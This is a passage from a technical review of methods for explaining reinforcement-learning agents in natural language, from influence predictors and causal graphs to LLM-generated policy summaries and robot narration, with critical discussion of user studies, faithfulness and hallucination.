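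The trial shows that a bare Q-value means almost nothing to most people. It is weaker evidence that the probabilities make good explanations, because a bare Q-value is easy to improve on and usefulness ratings don't measure whether a percentage is accurate. In one explanation, the humanoid robot said that it had gone left because left had a 95.8% chance of reaching the table and right had 89.7%. But the room task has two symmetric paths, and the simulated agents in the 2020 work ended up rating them about equally. The six-point gap probably reflects which side the robot had practised more, but the explanation presents it as a fact about the routes, and participants had no way to tell the difference.

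The 2020 paper warns that a robot that explains itself early in training may give a reason that sounds coherent but is wrong, and people may then trust it too much.

### Keeping the sources of reward apart

A single number, whether a Q-value or a percentage, mixes together everything the agent is trying to gain or avoid. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep these apart while the agent learns. They train an extra model, an influence predictor, for each source of reward. A robot that earns a reward at a goal and a penalty on some stairs would have two. Each predictor learns from the agent's own experience but sees only its own source of reward:

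U(s, a) = |r| + γ × max U(s′, a′)

This is close to the usual rule for learning Q-values, except that r is the reward from one source and the formula uses its absolute value, so a penalty of −1 on the stairs becomes an influence of 1. With γ at 0.5, the influence is 1 for the step onto the stairs, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 one step before that. Because the formula takes the maximum over the next actions, it measures how soon the agent could reach the stairs if it headed for them, not the risk it runs by following its policy. The predictors don't affect what the agent does.

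When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes and averages each influence along each one. Suppose the stairs average 0.30 on the upper route and 0.05 on the lower, while the goal averages 0.20 on both. The program drops the goal because it doesn't distinguish the routes, and assigns the stairs to the upper one. A template then produces the sentence "I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". Someone has to write the names and consequences, such as "stairs" and "fall down", by hand. The word "fear" comes from the template and is based only on the comparison of 0.30 with 0.05.

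This approach can explain a trade-off better than a single percentage can, because a route may score high for both the goal and the danger. But it only works if the danger has its own reward or penalty. In the example of the two routes to the charger, failure earns nothing, so a predictor has no penalty to learn from.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the method with 81 people on action prediction, a task in which people use explanations to predict what an agent will do next. Participants saw three small maps and, for each, guessed whether the agent would go up or down. Some of the coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants did not know which. After the first guess, the software chose the dangerous shape so that the guess was always wrong, then kept that choice for the remaining maps. Between guesses, each group saw a different kind of explanation.

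| Explanation | Second map correct | Third map correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 75% | 70% | 55% |

With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The task also suited the new method, because its sentences named the dangerous shape (for example, "dangerous blue obstacles"), which was the one fact participants needed for the next map. The study therefore shows that people can use such a fact when given it in words. When explaining their guesses, 71% of participants who had read the sentences referred to the kinds of information in them, compared with 28% for the Q-values and 21% for the heatmap. Participants also rated the sentences highest on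 everything except trust.

To check faithfulness, the researchers tested whether the predictors' combined outputs indicated the action that the agent took. They did in 72% of cases, or 76% with a trained classifier. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. A danger that the agent could reach on its tenth step has an influence of about 0.002 at the predictors' discount factor, but would have an influence of 0.91 at the agent's.

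A second experiment used Crafter, a survival game in which an agent has to gather materials and build tools before it can dig up a diamond. Fifteen predictors tracked achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The program named the strongest influences during the action in question and the next five steps, rather than averaging over the whole route. According to one explanation, the agent fetched wood from a sparse forest because the dense one would have meant worrying about its health and avoiding zombies. In nine runs with the same trained agent on the same map, the predictors' combined outputs differed from the agent's own values by an average of 3.1%. The researchers do not report testing these longer explanations with users.

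### Explaining through causes

Influence predictors can show that a route is close to danger, but not how one step makes a later one possible. In a strategy game, an agent may build a depot because depots let it have more soldiers, and soldiers win battles. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents such chains as a graph. Each node is a variable, such as the number of supply depots, and each arrow is labelled with the action through which one variable affects another. For instance, the number of soldiers depends on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains soldiers. A person draws the arrows, and during training the program fits an equation to each one, using the agent's record of states and actions.

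To answer a "why?" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the first variable in the chain and the last ones before the reward, omitting those in between to keep the answer short. To answer a "why not?" question, it compares two chains. In an example from the game *StarCraft II*, the agent has built a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the best number, according to the equations, is three. The number of barracks is the same in both cases, so the program leaves it out. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

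Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people equally into four groups. After watching clips and asking questions, each person made eight predictions about the agent, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. The group given causal explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16. The group given explanations from a more detailed causal graph averaged 10.2, the group given explanations that named only a relevant variable averaged 9.0, and the group given no explanations averaged 8.5. Only the first group scored significantly higher than the last two.

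Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. Even the best group scored far below the maximum. The explanations came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph, so the study can't separate the effect of the words from that of the picture. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to this work, makes the more basic criticism that the equations describe the environment but not the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. An agent that built depots because of a quirk in its training would get the same sensible explanation as one that had learned what depots are for.

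The follow-up therefore adds a small decision tree that approximates the policy, and keeps only the reasons that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. A second model predicts which later action the current one makes possible. The answer to "Why not build barracks?" might now be that the agent has fewer soldiers than the optimal 18, so it is training more to enable an attack. The tree matched the agent's choices 97% of the time in *StarCraft II* and 68% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

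In a study with 90 people and three game scenarios, participants gave better answers with the new explanations than with no explanation in all three scenarios. The earlier causal explanations had a significant advantage over no explanation in just one scenario, and only on one of the two statistical tests. The new explanations clearly outdid the earlier ones only in a building task, where participants had to choose their own next move to help the agent. They chose correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations, 50% with the earlier ones and 46% with none. A sentence that names the agent's next step is probably most useful to someone who has to prepare for it.

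Both versions need a person to draw the causal graph, which Saulières identifies as the main shortcoming of this work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes that requirement by having the program learn the graph from data. The method uses statistical tests to check whether variables are independent, and the number of tests can grow very quickly as variables are added.

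*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses a faster procedure. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of soldiers of each type on each side. For every ordered pair of variables, the program fits a model that predicts how the second will change, given the first and all the others. It then raises the first variable in the model and holds the others fixed. If at least 97.5% of the model's estimates of the effect have the same sign, the program draws an arrow from the first variable to the second. Learning a graph of 14 variables took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two standard methods. Programs that used the graphs to predict the agent's actions were right 86% to 91% of the time in four test environments. A plain decision tree was more accurate in the simplest environment and two to six percentage points less accurate in the other three.

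The researchers tested the system on eight experienced strategy-game players. The players answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the causal graphs, and four of eight when they instead had scores for how much each feature mattered and could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this study exploratory. One expert was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that two types of soldier each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that the arrows represented a trade-off in what the agent could produce. Both arrows disappear from the graph for the whole game when the program applies a stricter threshold.

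CausalXRL shows users graphs, so anyone who wants sentences would have to add templates or a language model. Zhang and colleagues intend the graphs to match the agent's behaviour in the games it has played, and do not claim that the graphs recover its internal reasoning. A sentence such as "the agent builds barracks in order to produce archers" would go further, because it would attribute a purpose to the agent when the graphs show only a pattern in its games.

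## Learning explanations from people's own words

In the methods described so far, designers wrote the phrases. Before general-purpose language models were widely available, several groups tried instead to use the words of people who had played the game or trained the agent.

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as translation from an agent's states and actions into English. The researchers used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by hopping between logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences for any move, which gave them a known right answer for every situation.

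They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a standard design for machine translation at the time. The encoder reads a sequence of symbols describing the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards. The decoder turns the result into a sentence one word at a time, giving more weight to the parts of the input that matter for the next word. In situations held back from training, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. These figures show that the network learned the grammar, which came from people.

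### From 225 remarks to 2,000

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained a network on real remarks. Sixty people played a version of *Frogger* that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone. Speech recognition transcribed their remarks, and the players corrected the text during the pause and again in a replay at the end. This produced more than 2,000 remarks, which went into the network without further cleaning.

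The network received the board as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, its last move and its remaining lives. In the "focused view", the string covered only the 7×7 block of squares around the frog, which was all a reinforcement-learning agent needed to play well. In the "complete view", it covered the whole board, and the researchers blanked out a random 20% of the squares during training to stop the network from relying on coincidences.

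The focused version explained one move with "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". The complete version gave a longer explanation, which described logs that would not arrive in time and ended with a plan to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen". Presumably the speech recognition transcribed "log" as "law" and the model learned the error from the transcripts.

The researchers showed 128 people five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and the human remark that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Half the participants saw the focused version and half the complete one. They rated how much each explanation gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions beat the random remarks on all four ratings and fell short of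 the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random remarks are easy to beat, because a comment about logs makes no sense on a road.

Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. They preferred the complete view by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 when a robot had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 when it had done something unexpected. They liked its detail and apparent planning, even where the grammar was poor.

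### Whose reasons are they?

These explanations give people's reasons, which may not be the agent's, and the same objection applied to the corridor robot's sentence about its battery. The network never receives the agent's Q-values, so it would produce the same sentence for an agent that made the same move at random to explore. In the 128-person study, the moves came from human players, so the ratings could not test whether the explanations matched an agent's reasons.

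The complete view may also draw on information that the agent does not consider, as Ehsan and Riedl (2020) expected in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. For example, a truck outside the agent's 7×7 squares cannot have been a reason for its move. Yet people preferred this version for diagnosing mistakes. One participant hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning", but the reasoning was a blend of what 60 players had said, so a repair based on it could easily target a fault that the agent doesn't have.

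The researchers reply that a rationale, their term for this kind of explanation, is meant to sound like what a person would say in the same situation, not to expose the agent's workings. People often explain their own behaviour without access to what caused it, and others still find the explanations useful. Rationales are also quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow, and a more technical method can supplement them when accuracy matters.

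This is a fair defence of the research, since the papers state that rationales need not be faithful. It is a weaker defence when someone who has not read the papers hears a robot say "I moved because...". The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. A person's after-the-fact reasons are useful partly because speaker and listener think in similar ways, so a plausible guess is often close to the truth. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues chose *Frogger* partly because reinforcement-learning agents do not learn to play it as people do. A rationale may be good enough for a game companion, or for pointing out what is happening on the screen. Using one to predict or repair an agent would require evidence that these studies did not collect, as none of them asked participants to predict what an agent would do next.

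The studies mostly measured how people felt about the agent. In the 2017 work, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically in a reskinned *Frogger*, where the robots had to fetch food through a field of rolling boulders. People were more satisfied with the robot that gave generated rationales than with the one that only announced its moves or the one that recited numbers.

However, satisfaction is a poor guide to how much people will trust a robot. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a similar study in which people thought the number-reciting robot was intelligent. The numbers were unlabelled Q-values. Participants with a background in AI associated them with logical thinking, while some of the others saw them as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The researchers had not intended to mislead anyone.

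Fluent sentences may also inflate trust, though the evidence is mixed. In *Explain yourself!* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a competitive board game, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. People found the explaining robot livelier and more human-like, but no more competent or intelligent.

### Reusing a trainer's instructions

A person helping to train an agent may already be giving it verbal instructions, such as "go left". In *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2017) proposed Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, a method in which the agent stores these instructions and reuses them to announce its next movements.

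The test case was Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down gently on a landing pad. The instructor can tell the agent to "fall to the left" (coded as −1), "fall straight down" (0) or "fall to the right" (+1). Nobody tells the agent what these codes mean, so it has to work that out from its own history, in which it may often have failed to follow the instructions.

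The method assumes that the agent was more likely to be following instructions in episodes that earned a high reward. It keeps only those episodes and measures how the lander's state changed over the n steps after each instruction:

Δs = s(t + n) − s(t)

It then sorts these changes into clusters of similar movements and averages the instructions within each cluster. Suppose one cluster contains ten drifts to the left, and the instruction was −1 for eight of them and 0 for the other two. The average is −0.8, so this kind of movement means "mostly left". A final step rescales the averages so they can be compared across clusters. As a result, the agent has finer gradations than its instructor used.

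To make an announcement, the program simulates the agent's current policy for n steps, finds the cluster the resulting movement belongs to, and shows that cluster's value. Fukuchi and colleagues used 60 steps and eight clusters.

This design can follow a policy that is still changing, because it uses the policy only to simulate the agent's movement. If further training turns an agent that drifts left into one that drops straight down, the simulated movement and the announcement both change, while the link between leftward movement and "left" stays valid. Hayes and Shah's method, by contrast, builds a model of the agent's behaviour and assumes that the behaviour won't change afterwards. However, this design has to put any new kind of movement into one of the old clusters, and it cannot announce a random exploratory move because the simulation always takes the action that the policy favours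 most.

In a second paper, *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) tested an improved version on an agent that kept learning. They concluded that explanations built from the immature agent could still work after more training.

The evidence that the announcements help people is weaker. In the first paper, nine male students watched the first 20 frames of each of 20 landings and predicted where the lander would come down. Five saw the announcements, shown as positions on a scale from left to right, and four did not. The two groups' accuracy differed significantly in only two landings. In one, the lander fell in a straight line and then curved sharply to the right, as the announcements had correctly indicated. In the other, it drifted gently left while the announcements stayed near the centre, and the students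 who saw them did worse. The clusters described movements to the right in more detail than movements to the left. With 20 comparisons, about one would normally reach significance by chance, so the study can't establish much either way.

The lander experiment also replaced the human instructor with a fixed rule, which said "fall to the left" whenever the lander was to the right of the pad. Real people are less consistent. The simulation used the game's own physics engine, so its forecasts were as accurate as possible. A robot in a kitchen would have neither such consistent instructions nor an exact simulation of its surroundings.

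### When the instructor wants something else

Reward is a sensible test of whether the agent followed instructions only if the instructor is guiding it toward the goal that earns reward. If the agent is rewarded for reaching the left pad while the instructor is trying to guide it to the right one, it scores highly when it ignores the instructions. It would then learn the wrong meanings for the instructor's words.

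In *Explaining Intelligent Agent's Future Motion on Basis of Vocabulary Learning*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2022) therefore added a step that infers the instructor's goal. The program searches for the goal that best explains the instructions, then measures obedience by how well each movement would have served that goal.

Fukuchi's (2023) doctoral thesis, written in Japanese, describes a larger test of this version. In 20 clips, 86 participants predicted where the lander would be five seconds later, with or without a bar chart showing how well each instruction fitted the coming movement. Marks on the ground were spaced 0.2 units apart.

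| Announcement | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.260 |
| Words learned by inferring the instructor's goal | 0.172 |
| Words learned when instructor and agent really shared a goal | 0.176 |
| Words learned by wrongly assuming a shared goal | 0.346 |

This is much better evidence than the first study's, because people predicted a real agent's behaviour and the announcements made them more accurate. Equally important, people did worse with badly learned words than with no announcement (last row).

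The agent's skill also affected how well the program learned the words. The program's labels for movements agreed with those of the shared-goal version 87% of the time when it learned from a skilled agent, and 70% when it learned from an unskilled one that often crashed or flew off the screen. An agent early in training provides few examples of following instructions, which is a drawback for a method meant to explain agents that are still learning. The instructions again came from a fixed rule, and the program knew in advance which goals were possible.

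### Explanations that also help the agent learn

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) wanted explanations to help the agent as well as the user. They built the explanations from concepts, which they define as ideas that belong to the domain, apply to many situations and relate to the goal. In chess, "king safety" is a concept but "knight in A4" isn't, because you can't tell who is winning from a knight's position alone.

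The method places moves and explanations in a joint embedding, a shared space in which each item is a short list of numbers and items that belong together lie close to each other. One network converts the states before and after a move into a point, and another does the same for a sentence. Training reduces the following error for each pair:

error = (distance − y)²

Here y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. At a distance of 0.3, a fitting pair has an error of 0.09 and a mismatched pair has an error of 0.49, so training pulls fitting pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To explain a new move, the program finds the move's point and retrieves the nearest sentence from a fixed list.

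The researchers tried this in Lunar Lander and in Connect 4, a game where two players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four. For Connect 4, they used about 328,000 moves paired with fitting explanations and 2.6 million mismatched pairs. The explanations came from templates written by experts, for example "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". The program retrieved the right explanation about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander.

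The same retrieval then helps train the agent through reward shaping, which gives small extra rewards for useful steps along the way. If the nearest sentence contains a concept such as blocking an opponent's win, the agent receives the reward attached to that concept. People still have to set the reward amounts, by hand or by trying different values.

In Connect 4, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent trained without reward shaping to reach a similar win rate, even though 13.9% of the explanations retrieved during training were wrong. In Lunar Lander, it learned about as well as an agent given the game's usual expert-designed rewards, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had derived the concepts from those rewards. In both games, they also labelled the moves with explicit rules, which could have triggered the extra rewards directly. The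 embedding would be most useful in tasks where nobody can write such rules, but the researchers did not test it on any.

A user study tested whether people played Connect 4 better after watching a trained agent with explanations. It split 75 people into five groups. Those who saw the retrieved explanations improved more than those who saw no information, only the agent's moves, or the moves with their values. They improved about as much as those who saw error-free explanations.

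In Lunar Lander, with 105 people in seven groups, the full explanations did not help. The agent acts many times a second, and nearly every action slows the lander, so the explanations kept repeating the same reasons. People improved significantly only when the program both removed less urgent reasons and grouped repeated actions, as in "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine". An expert set the thresholds for urgency by studying the agent's flights.

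These results show that the explanations can teach people to play, but not that people understood the agent, since no one had to predict its moves. The scoring also favoured the method, because participants earned points from the same reward functions that the agents had trained on. Someone who had just read about "center dominance" had therefore been told one way to earn points.

These explanations are more closely connected to the agent than the *Frogger* rationales are, if the agent trained with the shaping rewards. Such an agent was rewarded for controlling the centre, so the concept helped form its policy. Whether the concept caused a particular move is still unknown, because the program retrieves the sentence based on the move and its result, without using the agent's values.

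### What language models have replaced

General-purpose language models have made much of this work unnecessary. A language model can write a fluent remark about a frog and a truck from a description of the board, so nobody needs to record 60 players to get one. Das and colleagues left more varied wording to future work with language models, which can now produce it easily. Fukuchi's program began with no knowledge of what any word meant. The thesis suggests dictionaries and text collections as a remedy, but a language model already contains that knowledge.

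A model that can interpret the word "left" still cannot predict that a particular lander is about to go left unless something simulates the current policy or supplies a record of its behaviour, so the forecasting half of Fukuchi and colleagues' method remains useful. Reward shaping needs an answer at every training step, and finding the nearest of a few stored sentences takes far less computation than querying a large model.

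The objection to rationales also applies to language models, which learned to explain from what people have written. Like the *Frogger* network, a language model that receives only a board and a move can give a reason that a person might have had, which may not be the agent's. To do better, it needs data from the agent, such as the agent's values, its simulated futures or a readable surrogate of its policy.

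## Explanations written by large language models

A large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. Anyone using one to explain a policy must decide which data from the agent to include in the prompt and how much of the explaining to leave to the model.

A recurring failure in these explanations is hallucination, a statement that the agent's data do not support. Where the data run out, the language model tends to describe what a sensible agent would do, but the actual agent may have done something else, or done the same thing for another reason. Such hallucinations are hard to notice because they make sense.

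### One path through a decision tree

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the language model part of a surrogate for the agent's policy. The surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, trained to imitate the agent. Some of the training states come from runs in which the tree chooses the actions, so it also learns what the agent would do after the tree's mistakes. This requires asking the policy for its action in new states, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

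To explain an action, the program follows the tree from the top down to that action and turns each test along the way into a short sentence. The language model's prompt contains this decision path, a description of the task and three worked examples. In one path with 32 tests, 29 of the sentences describe something absent, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". The model has to pick out the few facts that matter and suggest what the agent is trying to do.

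The main test was a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, in which a medic rescues victims and an engineer clears rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand so they would know the right explanation. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them. "Search" agents explore every room first. "Fixed" agents ignore everything and walk a set route.

Some states are ambiguous. An engineer that moves east may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. Its next move will show which, but the decision path can show it earlier, because a Search agent's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, while a Rescue agent's path tests for rubble.

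An expert checked how often explanations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, identified the right strategy. Each figure in the first two columns covers 20 explanations.

| What the model received | Rescue, ambiguous states | Search, ambiguous states | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Current state and action only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

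Without the path, the model assumed that the engineer was there to clear rubble. That guess is reasonable given the task description, and it was often right for Rescue agents but always wrong for Search agents. A model that guesses this way will explain sensible agents fairly well but fail on odd ones, and users probably need explanations most when an agent behaves oddly.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the path, because the model received the path as English sentences but the recorded states as arrays of ones and zeros. The prompt with the path also included a warning that the agent might not be acting optimally, which the comparison prompts in this game lacked. Newer models might infer more from the recorded states. But no model could tell the two strategies apart from the current state and action alone, since both strategies produce the same move there.

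Even with the path, the explanations were better on strategy than on detail. In the ambiguous Search states, they gave the right destination only 35% of the time. The method also depends on how well the tree imitates the agent. The tree chose the same action 83% to 100% of the time in this game, but only 78% of the time in a version of Pac-Man, and the program gives no explanation when the two disagree. Even when they agree, the tree may have reached the action by a different process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an explanation needs only to be faithful enough to be useful.

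They also asked the model to predict each agent's next move from its own explanation. For Fixed agents, explanations based on recorded states led to the right move 65% of the time, because the model had detected that the agents kept going north and south, though it never identified why. When given the decision path, the model identified the strategy far more often but predicted only 40% of the moves, because a path covers the current action and may contain nothing about the next one. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation gives the right reason.

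### Whether readers notice the errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on 29 people, most of them college students. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from the model given the path, the model given recorded states, a template that listed the tests on the path, or a human expert.

Participants predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, but the paper gives two different sizes for the improvement. The main text gives an odds ratio of 4.0, while the appendix gives 14.2 and lists 4.0 for the comparison with the template. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.0 means being right 80% of the time, and 14.2 means 93%. According to both the main text and the appendix, the path-based explanations also led to better predictions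 than the template and the explanations based on recorded states. They did not differ significantly from the human expert's explanations, although that comparison rested on just 16 cases in which only one of the two led to a correct prediction.

However, when participants compared explanations side by side, they did not significantly prefer the path-based ones to those based on recorded states. Some said in interviews that they had noticed the explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway because it could have been true of a different agent.

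Participants also marked anything they thought was false. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect them. But the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a standard error compatible with values from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had some ability that the study was too small to show. Designers still have no grounds for relying on users to catch the errors.

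### Summarising fifty episodes

A decision path covers one state. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, instead ask a language model for a policy summary, using records of the agent's behaviour. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. The program runs the trained agent for 50 episodes.
2. At every step, it writes a caption for what the agent sees and another for what it does, such as "move forward", and stores them with the reward so far.
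3. It puts all the captions into one prompt, along with a description of the task and instructions for the summary, and has the model write ten summaries.
4. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and finds the average position. It then picks the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

The last step is a compromise, because summaries near the average tend to be general and those far from it tend to focus on particular situations. The choice favours a typical summary, but no step compares it with the recorded episodes, so a false claim that appeared in most of the ten drafts would probably remain in the final summary.

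The researchers used the method on seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. According to the summary for a well-trained agent, it usually took 15 to 25 steps, and the true average was 20.25. The summary for an agent that could see only a 3×3 area described it as following the wall on its right. A third agent acted at random, and the model described its behaviour as unstructured instead of inventing a strategy for it. The 50 episodes the model was given were evidently enough to overcome its tendency to describe behaviour as sensible.

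To check the summaries, six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning each watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries, following similar instructions. The researchers split every summary into points and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Recall is the share of an expert's points that the model's summary covered. If an expert made six points and the model's summary fully covered four and partly covered one, recall would be 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. Precision is the share of the model's points that the experts accepted, including points they had not thought of.

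Average recall was 0.814 and average precision 0.819. Experts differed a good deal, so the same summary of the well-trained agent had a recall of 0.50 against one expert's points and 0.92 against another's. All the relevant experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A log of observations and moves contains no record of checking, although a careful person would check.

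Admoni and colleagues take the precision score to mean that hallucinations were minimal, but the test was lenient. The experts had seen two minutes of video, so they could judge whether a claim fitted that footage but not whether it held across 50 episodes. They also judged the model's additional points by reading them and saying whether they agreed, which makes it easy to accept anything plausible.

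A later version, retitled *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), adds two agents that play the survival game Crafter. Crafter episodes can be too long for one prompt, so the program splits the captions into parts and has the model summarise each part, then summarise the summaries. Average recall rose to 0.840 and precision to 0.839. The whole increase comes from the two new agents, as the earlier agents' scores did not change.

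One of the Crafter agents chose its actions at random. The model's summary described the agent as having a "Poor Survival Strategy" and failing to learn from its mistakes. The summary correctly reported that the agent kept trying to craft things without the materials, but an agent that picks actions at random has no strategy and could not have learned anything. Experts gave this summary the highest precision of all, 0.929, so a high rating did not rule out false claims about the agent's intentions.

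The later paper also compares claims from the summaries with performance figures, but these figures can't show how an agent succeeds. For an agent that had to get past a strip of lava, a table gives a 100% success rate as support for the claim "Jumps gap consistently", although MiniGrid agents cannot jump. The phrase may be the researchers' own shorthand, but the success rate would be the same if the model had made up the claim.

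The user study is the same in both versions and had 192 participants after exclusions. They watched two minutes of an agent in the key-and-door task, then rated the written summary and a video summary made by a program that picks important and varied moments. The text was chosen by 75.5% as better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. In a second task, participants saw either text or video summaries and matched each summary to one of three short clips of different agents. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents.

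Comments from several participants suggest that they liked the text partly because they felt it told them why the agent acted as it did. One believed that it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But the agent was a neural network with no such rule written into it, and the language model had seen only captions of its behaviour, so these participants had mistaken a description of a pattern for an explanation of its cause.

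### Narrating a physical robot

Writing captions is easy when a program can read the exact state of a simulated grid. It is harder for a physical robot, which produces camera images, joint positions and planning messages at different rates, and more of them than anyone could read.

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso addressed an earlier form of this problem in 2016 under the name "verbalization". Their program used sentence templates to describe the route that a mobile robot had taken through a building. Users could choose how abstract and how detailed the description was, and which part of the route it covered.

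Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, replace the templates with a language model. Their system, RONAR, narrates what a one-armed home robot does during jobs such as microwaving lunch or putting a dirty cup in the sink. RONAR first aligns the different kinds of data in time and looks for key events. It adds up the changes in the camera image and the robot's joints, and marks an event when the total passes a threshold or when the robot moves to a new stage of its plan.

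For each event, the system prepares three summaries. One lists nearby objects, their distances and their positions relative to one another. Another describes the state of the robot's parts. The third gives the overall task, the current sub-goal and the outcomes of earlier sub-goals. The language model then uses these summaries and its earlier narration to write the next part, which helps it avoid repeating itself. Users can ask for alerts only, a plain account without figures, or a full account for debugging.

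Unlike most agents trained by reinforcement learning, this robot follows an explicit plan. The plan gives the model the current sub-goal, such as picking up the cup, so the model does not have to infer it. If the same system were applied to a learned policy, the goals would have to come from another source or be inferred by the model.

The system can also miss failures when it selects events. An average run had 1,018 frames. Keeping about 87 of them captured 66% of the failures, and keeping 251 captured 74%. If the system leaves out the moment when a cup slips, the model has only the frames before and after, and it may well describe a successful grasp.

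Wang and colleagues collected 70 runs with 76 failures, and experts labelled when and why each failure happened. Measured against these labels, RONAR anticipated and explained failures about 11% better than an earlier system, REFLECT, and located them in time about equally well. In a study with 24 people, its narration scored 4.50 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.13 for a language model that received all the raw sensor data as text. The comparison with expert labels is stronger evidence, because the ratings covered naturalness, informativeness and coherence, and a false narration can score well on all three.

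### Choosing and running other tools

In all these systems, the designers decide in advance what data the model will get. But a user may want a different kind of explanation for each question, and may not know which kinds exist. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) let language models make that choice in *TalkToAgent*. They tested it on a standard process-control problem, in which an agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the water in two lower tanks at target levels. Two upper tanks drain into the lower ones, and each pump affects more than one tank, so correcting one level can disturb another.

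The system consists of five copies of a language model, each with different instructions. A coordinator reads the question and selects a tool, or returns an error if none fits. An explainer puts the tool's output into words. The other three handle questions that need new code. A coder writes the code, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests repairs when it doesn't.

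Some of the tools estimate how much each input, such as the error in one tank's level, contributed to the agent's action. Others break a Q-value down into the separate parts of the reward and the times at which the agent can expect them:

Q(s, a) = expected sum, over every reward part k and every future step t, of γᵗ × r(t, k)

Here γ is the discount factor, and r(t, k) is what part k contributes at step t. In the tank problem, the reward has one part for each lower tank and a small penalty for sudden changes in voltage. The coder splits the original reward function, and a simulation supplies the future steps. The result can show, for example, that the agent corrected tank 2 first and attended to both tanks later.

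The remaining tools simulate alternatives. A user can ask what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts, if a simple on-off controller took over for a while, or if the agent behaved more cautiously. For the last of these, the system has to turn an adjective into a number. It uses the formula

new action now = new action before + α × (agent's action now − new action before)

and the coordinator picks α to match the wording, below 1 for "conservative" and above 1 for "aggressive". Suppose the agent raises a pump from 2 volts to 4 and holds it there. With α at 0.3, the cautious version goes to 2.6 volts, then 3.02, then 3.31. This shows how the tanks would respond to gentler control. It does not show how the agent would have behaved if someone had trained it to be cautious.

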